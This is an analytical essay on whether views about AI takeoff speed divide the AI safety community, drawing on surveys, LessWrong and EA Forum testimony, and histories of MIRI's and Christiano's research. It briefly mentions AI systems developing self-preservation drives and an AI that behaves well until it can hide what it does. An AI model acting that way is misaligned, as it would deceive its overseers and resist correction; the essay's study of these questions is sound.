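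These groups don't match the camps around Yudkowsky and Christiano. In the older dispute, a missing breakthrough was a reason to expect a sudden jump, but interviewees who thought a breakthrough was missing often doubted that an explosion would happen. One company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement doesn't happen today and will begin when somebody gets it working. The researcher expected it to be "much more gradual".

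Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia to join them, which would be a selection effect. Others cited experience, including a former company researcher who said that people inside had watched earlier arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. If company staff have seen better systems than outsiders have, their agreement could be explained by shared evidence, without group loyalty.

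Field and colleagues looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or taken part in workshops on related topics, and found ten of the 25 participants through contacts and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. This is a good way to collect a range of opinions, but because the sample was not random, it can't show how common each opinion is.

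*Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute, which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms, as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier rate of progress. The question is about speed, so the acceleration could still follow a smooth curve.

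The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5 and 18 percent, so most of the gap closed, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimate. If the two groups had been defending their positions to belong to a group, a hypothetical test result should not have brought them together so easily.

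The experts and superforecasters disagreed about what the acceleration would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when METR asked them to suppose that progress had become ten times faster. The superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. METR calls the results only suggestive, because there were 18 respondents and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Neither group corresponds to a camp in alignment research.

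Larger surveys have been less directly about takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it based a round of questions on the idea that AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities, but the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* are about coding scores, junior hiring, company valuations and data centres. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

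Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI to care about all sentient beings, polled the alignment community in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports answers from 14 selected researchers and 1,444 votes from EA Forum users on up to 15 statements. The statements covered subjects such as safety tests, animal suffering and deceptive AI, but not takeoff. AI Impacts' repeated surveys of machine-learning researchers include questions about the speed of progress, but their respondents come from the whole profession. None of these surveys from 2025 and 2026 included a question asking alignment researchers directly whether they expect a sudden or a gradual takeoff.

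Answers to such a question would depend heavily on its wording. One reader of CaML's polls complained that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. A statement such as "I expect a slow takeoff" would have the same problem.

### Beliefs that come in bundles

The second test is about which beliefs people tend to hold together. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses, about 10 percent. Respondents rated nine statements about AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered risk, timelines and the nature of future AI, but not takeoff.

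Field found that beliefs fell into two groups. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" view tended to think that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

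Reasoning alone could produce both bundles. Someone who thinks AI will have no goals of its own has good reason to expect the off switch to work, and therefore to think the risks are overstated. The links are also looser than the word "bundle" suggests. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* found a correlation of the same size between short timelines and high risk estimates among the 59 attendees it surveyed.

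Beliefs that have little logical connection to the rest are a better test of whether beliefs follow affiliation, and Field's survey included one. Agreement that some AIs may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, was only minimally correlated with the other beliefs. If the bundles were the platforms of two opposing groups, we might expect their members to disagree about this too. Respondents also agreed about the value of safety work. Those from industry were the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, with an average of 3.57, but the least likely to agree that safety work slows progress and wastes time, with an average of 1.86. This is surprising if the "tool" view marks membership in a group hostile to safety researchers.

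Affiliation predicted some answers strongly. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics. They averaged 1.29 on whether we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 2.93 for academics. But safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of the sample. Their averages are all sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the research, so their answers could be similar for reasons that don't apply to safety researchers in general.

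Field thinks unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the causation could run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention AGI, for comparison. Their views hardly changed, which he took as a sign of robust worldviews, but a short text is a weak test of whether an expert will respond to evidence.

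The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has better evidence that people link speed to risk by reasoning, because the same forecasters answered for different scenarios. In the round from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists both reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The scenarios describe how capable AI is by 2030, so they are closer to timelines than to continuity.

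In the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. If the experts were split into two hostile camps, each sure of its answers, disagreement would account for a much larger share. However, an average over many questions could hide a few on which such camps exist.

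Temperament could also produce bundles of opinions. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024 and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. A statistical model using researchers' scores on tests of personality and moral values predicted their positions on alignment questions better than chance. Of these scores, how much a person valued liberty best predicted support for pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that opinions with no logical connection could go together because they appeal to the same kind of person, rather than because a group requires them.

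### What researchers think their colleagues believe

AE Studio's main contribution is a comparison between researchers' own views and the views they attributed to their community. Respondents rated statements worded as "I think X", and later rated the same statements worded as "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X". AE Studio promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent and recruited them by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

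Survey respondents were wrong about several of their colleagues' views. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They thought others would see advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research as incompatible, but most disagreed. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

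AE Studio's published findings don't cover takeoff. The survey included a statement about superintelligence within five years as well as the one about AGI, but the answers don't show how much time people expected between the two. Someone who expects AGI in six years and superintelligence a week later would reject both statements, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2070.

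The mistakes matter for the marker hypothesis because people adjust what they say to what they think others believe. A researcher who doubts that AGI is five years away may keep quiet if they assume that everyone else expects it by then, even though most colleagues share the doubt. A belief could then mark membership in a community where only a minority holds it. But the survey didn't measure whether anyone kept quiet, and researchers might also have misjudged their colleagues' views simply because the most worried people write the most.

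Alternatively, the researchers' impression may have been accurate and the sample misleading. Only about 40 percent of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and most were under 30. None of those who named their employer worked at MIRI. If senior researchers had shorter timelines and didn't fill in a form posted on a forum, respondents may have correctly described a community that the survey missed.

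Respondents judged their colleagues' research preferences much more accurately than their colleagues' timelines. They were most enthusiastic about testing AI models for dangerous abilities and about interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. They correctly predicted that others would rank these areas the same way. Researchers can see which projects their colleagues choose, but have to guess their timelines from conversations and forum posts. Beliefs about takeoff are at least as hard to observe, so researchers may well misjudge those too.

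## Did people pay a social price for holding the wrong view?

The third test for an identity marker is whether dissenters suffer socially in ways that the quality of their arguments doesn't explain. The evidence is mostly testimony. Some witnesses describe what they saw or believed, and others repeat what someone told them. Much of the rest is writers' interpretation of why other people hold their views. Nearly all of the evidence concerns timelines, risk estimates or, more recently, whether anyone should build superintelligence, and none of the witnesses describes losing anything over a view about takeoff.

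### The comfort of moderate views

In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued on LessWrong that working as a "moderate" has advantages for clear thinking. Moderates, in his sense, press AI companies for relatively cheap safety measures, while radicals want drastic changes in how the world governs AI. Yudkowsky replied that people become moderates by believing "nice-sounding moderate things". Before ChatGPT, he wrote, people could go to social gatherings in the circle around Open Philanthropy and the AI companies "without anyone feeling uncomfortable" if they held views such as a forecast of AGI in 2050 and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe.

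Both figures came from reports by Open Philanthropy staff, and neither is an estimate about takeoff. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" report used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, and gave a median date of about 2050. Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky thinks this method makes an outcome look less likely than it is, because each extra step lowers the result.

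Yudkowsky's comment is an interpretation. He named nobody who had lost an invitation, and he didn't distinguish selection from social pressure. Only social pressure would have penalized people for their views, and if it existed, we would expect some people to have softened their forecasts after joining.

The replies began with a correction to Yudkowsky's claim that Carlsmith gave only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith's 80 percent was the probability of strong incentives to build a more specific kind of system, one that beats the best humans at important tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands the effects of gaining power over people. The commenter who pointed this out would have said 90 or 95 percent, and agreed that Carlsmith's method was flawed and his report importantly wrong. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

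Readers also disagreed about how bad the 2050 forecast was. Cotra gave a wide range of dates for transformative AI, with about a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040. Yudkowsky had declined in 2021 to name a year, but said his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Suppose his median was 2040. If transformative AI arrives by then, his forecast gains on Cotra's by a factor of 2 (0.50/0.25) under Bayes' rule, and two honest people could easily differ by that much on a hard question.

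Yudkowsky objected to the reasoning more than the number, and another commenter thought his objection depended on hindsight. The commenter imagined a reader, Bob, who had heard all the arguments at the time and found the question confusing. A few years later Bob learns how some of it turned out, and Yudkowsky tells him the answer was obvious all along. Bob will be tempted to agree, although he has heard no new argument. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended Yudkowsky with the example of a mathematical proof that stands for years until somebody finds a counterexample. Mathematicians then discover the faulty step, which anyone could have spotted from the start, so it makes sense to ask why nobody did. Wentworth thought that in this case the wish to sound moderate was a large part of the answer.

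Yudkowsky had criticized Cotra's method at length in December 2021, so he wasn't relying on hindsight when he called it a mistake. But spotting the error early doesn't show that he was right about its cause, because people also get hard questions wrong without social pressure.

### Muehlhauser's denial

Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI before moving to Open Philanthropy to work on AI governance, has given first-hand testimony on the other side. Yudkowsky had contrasted his own message, that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone dies, with the milder wording common in effective altruism, that the outcome is hard to predict but the danger is worryingly high. Yudkowsky seemed to think that people chose the milder wording because it was acceptable in polite company. Muehlhauser, speaking only for himself, wrote that since 2010 he had thought, from his own reading of the arguments, that superintelligence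 built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He said that he and Yudkowsky still differed over how confident anyone can reasonably be about poorly understood future technology. He also wanted people who hold the blunter view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly.

By this account, Muehlhauser remained pessimistic when he moved to Open Philanthropy, which is evidence that it didn't strongly penalise that view. But he was recalling his beliefs from many years earlier, and if Kahan is right that identity-protective cognition is unconscious, nobody can rule it out by introspection. Muehlhauser also distinguishes his own reading from his "all-things-considered" view, which partly defers to many others and hasn't always been above "probably". If those people had toned down their estimates to seem reasonable, deferring to them would have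 lowered his estimate too, even if nobody had pressured him.

Other people in effective altruism remembered little conformity about timelines. One had never put much weight on Cotra's report and said the same of most people they knew. Another, drawing on experience from 2022, doubted that Open Philanthropy had much control over people's views on timelines. These accounts are first-hand, but each covers only one person's acquaintances. A critic of Open Philanthropy replied that a powerful organisation doesn't need to punish particular opinions, just as a dictator doesn't need to tell people to compliment his clothes. That could be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because the theory then fits whether or not anyone sees a penalty.

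### Derision from the other side

Yudkowsky's tone may also penalize people for holding certain views. He called the 2050 forecast "nuts in retrospect", with an expletive, and one reader defended such derision as a useful signal that others should not cooperate with something. Another replied that derision mixes two messages. The speaker may be warning listeners that the target isn't worth their time, or threatening to deride and exclude them too if they take it seriously. Such a threat would be a social penalty for holding moderate views.

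The commenter who imagined Bob thought that Yudkowsky's certainty also wins him followers. In the commenter's view, it makes some people who lean towards pessimism more comfortable stating a high p(doom), and it invites them to join what is presented as the side that was right all along. It doesn't persuade his opponents, because they don't share his premises, and the few people who already agree with him don't need persuading. The commenter had a few specific people in mind but didn't name them, so this account is an interpretation based partly on first-hand observation. If it is correct, the same risk estimate can raise a person's standing with one audience and lower it with another.

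### Reasons to keep quiet

People sometimes keep their views to themselves for reasons other than fear of a penalty. In December 2025, in the post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked for evidence against his account of Open Philanthropy, including his claim that its beliefs about timelines and risk controlled its grants. A commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or considered senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this secret. They worried that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

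This testimony is first-hand, but it comes seven years after the event, and the witness couldn't say who was there. The witness's view that the secrecy significantly affected what Open Philanthropy signalled at the time is an interpretation. The hosts' stated reason for the secrecy has nothing to do with embarrassment. Still, the talk suggests that some well-connected people took short timelines seriously in private, and an outsider who heard only public statements could easily have thought such views rarer and less respectable than they were.

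Jessica Taylor described a similar motive in a 2019 LessWrong essay that called short AI timelines a scam. A well-regarded person in AI risk had discouraged her from writing publicly about the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might bring AI sooner. Taylor distrusted this kind of secrecy. If an organisation says that AGI is close and that its reasons are too dangerous to share, nobody can check them. One of her readers thought there were ordinary reasons to hide an opinion. For example, a student who hopes to become a government policy analyst may keep unpopular views private, and even admitting that they have something to hide could harm their chances.

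Yudkowsky thinks the penalty for short timelines has since disappeared. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked only for opinions from before ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had changed which views earned people "contemptuous looks and lowered status". He wrote that someone whose median timeline is more than 30 years can now lose a lot of credit, while there are "no big social penalties" for a median before 2055.

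If Yudkowsky is right, the social meaning of short timelines changed, as it did in Kahan's experiments, but the evidence changed too, because ChatGPT showed that AI was advancing quickly. A person who shortened their timelines in 2023 could have been responding to the technology, to their friends or to both. People who publicly shortened their timelines before ChatGPT are more informative because, on Yudkowsky's account, they still faced a social penalty for doing so.

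### Taylor's argument from money and status

Taylor argued that incentives distort timelines in the opposite direction, making people expect AI too soon. Optimistic entrepreneurs raise more money than cautious ones. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project got 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and many people already considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of a rival also brings in money. In the 1980s, when Japan's government was funding an ambitious AI programme, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to get more support from Washington, according to colleagues who spoke privately to the *New York Times*.

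Her clearest case of ostracism is from the 1960s. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods then popular in AI could not produce general intelligence. He remembered that colleagues at MIT who worked on AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, openly criticized Dreyfus's positions but made a point of eating with him because he thought the others were treating Dreyfus badly. This is close to the comparison the third test needs. Weizenbaum thought Dreyfus was wrong and still judged the penalty unfair, so doubts about Dreyfus's competence don't fully explain it. Both men described their own experiences, and Taylor repeats their accounts second-hand. However, these were AI researchers, long before AI safety was a field.

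Taylor's modern example is weaker. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind today's AI, researchers told him on Twitter to propose his own solutions or to make his case at scientific conferences instead of in magazines. Taylor saw this as a profession protecting itself. One of the researchers, Zachary Lipton, told her she had quoted him slightly out of context, and she added a note that he agreed with Marcus on the point at issue.

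Some of her readers thought the argument could work just as well in reverse. One objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a "scam", and said that most of the people they knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. That reader thought someone could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. Another began to make that case, saying that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype and remembered losing funding when earlier hype collapsed. A third pointed out that nonprofits and universities also gain from calling a technology dangerous, because people then come to them for guidance. Six years later, one participant wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated it.

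Taylor and Yudkowsky could both be right, since she wrote mainly about technology executives and AI researchers and he wrote about a foundation. But if critics can attribute short timelines to greed and long ones to a desire for respectability, they can dismiss any forecast without examining it. To test either account, we would need to check whether people's forecasts changed when they moved between a company and a foundation while the evidence about AI stayed the same.

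### A study of the field's culture

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of how the AI safety community sustains itself. They examined its web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Forums and career advice bring in people who share certain ideas about existential risk, and some of them then do the research and forecasting that spread those ideas further. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that members of the same community have posted online.

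*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography. It reports that they observed close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. This account is second-hand, and its writers present their code as a remedy for these problems. In a community that relies on reputation, an unpopular opinion could harm the person who holds it. Testing this would require following people who dissented to see what happened to them, but Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain what holds the community together.

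When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't identify the main takeaway, but didn't dispute the findings.

Ahmed and colleagues contrast AI safety with AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on the harms that AI already causes. AI safety includes both people who expect a sudden takeoff and people who expect a gradual one. A writer on the EA Forum described a similar divide after several years of talking to effective altruists in AI safety. The writer said the threat of an AI takeover was so vivid to them that they discussed only how it would happen: "Is it FOOM? Or gradual?" According to the writer, they sometimes assumed that people outside this worldview hadn't engaged with the arguments, reasoned badly, were evil or were in denial. If that is accurate, doubting that powerful AI is near and dangerous may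 lower a person's standing in this group, while either view of takeoff is acceptable.

The writer admitted that the description was based on "vibes". A reader objected that people at a conference for the wider AI safety field were careful about uncertainty and also worried about inequality, war, pandemics and climate change. The writer agreed that the description applied only to effective altruists.

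### Tegmark's two camps

By 2025 people were also dividing the field by whether anyone should race to build superintelligence. That October Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, asked LessWrong readers which of two AI safety camps they were in. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign it, and none did.

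Tegmark reported that someone at a top AI company would have signed the statement but feared the professional consequences. This is the most direct claim of a current penalty, but it is second-hand and anonymous. An OpenAI researcher who disagreed with the statement replied that colleagues who wanted to sign it should do so, and did not expect them to suffer for it. The researcher knew of nobody who had faced pushback for signing an earlier petition in favour of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Even if the fear was justified, an employer might penalise staff for calling for a ban on its main project rather than for belonging to a particular group.

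Tegmark also invited employees to email him a promise to sign if some number of their colleagues, such as five or ten, did. If many made that promise and then signed once enough others had, it would be good evidence that fear had kept them quiet.

Several readers didn't fit either camp, so declining to sign the statement was poor evidence that someone wanted a race. One wanted strong global coordination as well as preparation in case it failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Another liked the statement's first condition but objected to the demand for public support, because they were sceptical of deciding such things by polls or votes. The OpenAI researcher feared a prohibition would push AI development into secrecy.

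Other readers objected that the question itself would harden the division. One worried that naming the groups would make them more real, and another thought that encouraging people to form factions was bad form on LessWrong. A commenter in the thread about moderates had made a similar argument, saying that calling people "radicals" already treated them as outsiders. A defender of Tegmark's post replied that the two groups had very different aims and that it was better to say so. This defender also directly endorsed social penalties, writing that to prevent a catastrophe, "Sometimes you have to shame people." The stated reason was that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and people often shame others for dangerous behaviour without thinking about group membership.

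*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark on LessWrong, explains how asking people to choose a side might create the sides. One plan is to stop the race to superintelligence through international agreement, and the other is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can support both, but people who sincerely work on the second plan often belong to the same communities as people who want to build superintelligence first for status and have found reasons to justify it. Asking everyone to choose could push the sincere group closer to the status-seekers and make them reluctant to support an international agreement, even if they would favour one based on their own beliefs. This is an interpretation, but an experiment could test it by asking half of a sample whether they support an agreement, and asking the other half the same question after making them choose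 a camp.

### Has the marker moved?

Commenters on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* still argued about takeoff, but the two sides were defined by what they wanted to do. Takeoff was one of several questions that might lead someone to favour either plan. One commenter listed the likelihood of "FOOM" alongside whether AI systems would accept correction, whether they would be at least slightly kind to humans, and whether a long pause would make the world less stable. Someone who expects FOOM has reason to fear that the next training run could be the last, while someone who doesn't may see more room to continue. The commenter was less than about 75 percent confident on any of the listed questions about AI.

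The question of whether to build superintelligence is also better suited to marking membership than takeoff is, because anyone can look up who has signed a statement about it, while most people never publish their takeoff forecasts. Between 2018 and 2021, people in the field certainly linked views on takeoff to particular people and organisations. But to say that the marker has moved from takeoff to building superintelligence, we would need some evidence that people once rewarded or punished each other for their views on takeoff. The available testimony about penalties concerns other beliefs.

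## Which research does each view recommend, and did researchers follow it?

Beliefs about takeoff could divide researchers even if nobody rewarded or punished them, because people who expect a jump in AI capabilities have reason to prepare differently from people who expect steady progress. The argument linking each forecast to a kind of research is short, but it can fail at several steps. Researchers who publicly explained their choice of research usually gave reasons other than takeoff.

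### From a forecast to a research agenda

If AI ability jumps, the last system before the jump will be much weaker than the first one after it, so experiments on the weaker system may reveal little about the stronger one. If the stronger system can overpower its developers, they need an alignment method that works the first time, and they have to develop it before they have anything similar to test it on. This favours theoretical work such as agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on idealised reasoning and goals.

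If progress is gradual, each system resembles the one before, so a method that works on this year's models has a good chance of working on next year's after some adjustment. Failures would show up while AI is still too weak to do irreparable harm, and governments would have time to respond. This view favours research on governance and on prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with present machine-learning methods.

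The case for theory assumes that a much more capable system would also work differently inside. But a neural network that suddenly became brilliant at science might have the same design and training as its predecessor, and some methods of inspecting it could still work. A jump in capability could also stop short of the level at which AI can overpower anyone, leaving researchers a chance to try again. Theorems about an idealised agent may not apply to the systems companies build, and even a correct theory is useless if it comes too late.

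The case for experimenting on weaker models can fail because a smooth rise in ability can bring a sudden change in behaviour, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that behaves well until it can hide everything it does. Commercial pressure could make this worse, because a company that retrains its model whenever customers complain removes only the faults they notice. Years of practice on weaker models could then leave the most dangerous faults in place.

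Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists "approximate continuity" among its core assumptions, meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. DeepMind concludes that it can test and correct its safety methods as models improve, and that these methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable AI. But a continuous takeoff can still be quick. If AI did ten years' worth of research in one year, researchers could still learn from each system about the next, but they would have a tenth of the time, and legislatures would be no faster than before. Continuity is therefore a better reason to run experiments than to rely on governments to react.

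It is also unclear how much institutions would gain from extra time. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, an EA Forum essay, argues that wider use of AI before an explosion of AI progress would be good on balance. For example, governments might use it to make better decisions. But the same AI could spread misinformation and help people build biological weapons as well as defend against them.

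### Why people who disagree may choose the same work

The best choice of research also depends on leverage, or how much more the same effort would achieve in one possible future than in another. If takeoff is gradual, companies will run into many alignment problems in their own products and will have commercial reasons to work on them, so a researcher worried about catastrophe adds less by working on the same problems. If takeoff is sudden, the danger may never look more obvious than it does today, and the people already worried will have to do most of the work. A researcher might therefore do more good by preparing for the future they consider less likely.

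Suppose that agenda F, on theoretical foundations, is worth 4 units if takeoff is sudden and 1 if it is gradual. Agenda G, on experiments with present models, is worth 1 unit if takeoff is sudden and 2 if it is gradual. If p is the probability of a sudden takeoff, the expected values are:

F: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

G: 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

F is better whenever p is above 1/4. Someone who puts p at 1/3, as Christiano roughly did in 2018, gets 2 units from F and about 1.7 from G. Someone who puts p at 9/10 gets 3.7 from F and 1.1 from G. These two people would be on opposite sides of the takeoff debate, but both should choose F.

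The result depends on the invented payoffs. If theory is so difficult that F is worth only 2 units in a sudden takeoff, the threshold rises to 1/2 and the two people should choose differently. Doubts about theory can also outweigh a firm belief in a sudden takeoff. For example, experiments might have a 50 percent chance of preventing catastrophe in a gradual takeoff and none in a sudden one, while theory has a 5 percent chance in either. Someone who is 80 percent sure of a sudden takeoff should then still choose experiments, because their overall chance of success is 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for theory.

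The hundredth researcher on a problem usually adds less than the first. Some theory is worth starting early even if takeoff is gradual, because ideas take years to mature and spread no matter how many people work on them. So people who agree about takeoff can have good reasons to work on different things, and a person's research is weak evidence of what they believe about it.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

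Yudkowsky defended sudden takeoff in 2008 and again in 2021, but this belief does not seem to have settled MIRI's research, because the organisation's strategy changed repeatedly. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and good reasoning, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

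The next change came in 2017, and MIRI attributed it to shorter timelines. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI staff gave AGI a moderately higher probability of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. One reason was AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had beaten top Go players without any major conceptual advance. Shorter timelines affected which research could be useful in time, and made it more likely that AGI would resemble existing machine-learning systems. Takeoff came up in the document only in the title of an essay that MIRI recommended.

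*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described MIRI's new research without mentioning takeoff. MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, and wanted it designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. Soares expected an AGI built on principles like those of existing systems to be too opaque to align in practice. He also wanted to resolve basic confusions about what words such as "optimisation" mean, and called this "deconfusion". He argued that speed was essential and that MIRI was better suited to this work than to outreach.

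Soares also thought that, apart from wanting humanity to survive, MIRI's staff probably had most in common a taste for getting the foundations of things right. Many had a background in physics. MIRI had previously hired only people whose taste in research closely matched its own, and was now relaxing that requirement somewhat. This is good evidence that MIRI selected people by research taste. Someone who loved foundational mathematics had a reason to join MIRI whatever they thought about takeoff, and once there would work alongside people who expected a jump.

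Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed" by the end of that year. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because progress seemed too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment looked. MIRI moved its main effort away from the project but continued agent foundations research on a smaller scale. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, so the failure didn't lead them to take up prosaic alignment. But Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, said his biggest project of the year was probably an overview of 11 proposals, which covered the leading prosaic ones.

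In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Bourgon gave several reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone finding a technical solution in time, though until recently it had had much more hope in one than in an international agreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

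In a note to the update, one colleague disagreed about MIRI's skills and about political prospects, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The colleague wanted more staff doing experiments and expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than seeking substantial regulation within one to three years.

Governance work can make sense even for people who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The simple argument treats it as a better fit for gradual takeoff, because governments need time to react. But MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI before anyone builds it, and such a halt doesn't depend on getting a warning from weaker systems first.

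A belief that stayed the same can't by itself explain why MIRI's strategy changed. It could explain MIRI's continuing doubt that experiments on current models would lead to a solution, but so would Soares's worry about opacity, even if takeoff were gradual. Strategy statements may also leave out beliefs that their writers take for granted, so the lack of any mention of takeoff doesn't prove that beliefs about it had no influence. Bourgon wrote that if a "stereotypical" MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, MIRI should drop it. MIRI has done so with strategies, but the updates don't record a similar change in its beliefs about takeoff.

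### Christiano's path

Christiano argued for prosaic alignment in 2016, more than a year before he published "Takeoff speeds". He thought developers might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. If so, researchers could start work on aligning it immediately, since they already had a rough idea of what it would look like. His argument is about the kind of AI people will build, and it could hold whether or not AI's abilities jump.

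At OpenAI he helped develop a method for training AI on human judgements. In a 2017 experiment, people repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A model learned to predict their choices, and researchers trained the robot to move in ways the model predicted people would choose. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 judgements. Companies later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions.

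Christiano also worked on how people could supervise AI that is better than they are at a task. In his proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to match the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and repeat the process with the new one. Each assistant learns from a team that is only slightly more capable than the previous assistant. The method suits gradual progress, because a sudden gain in ability during one round could produce an assistant that the team can no longer judge.

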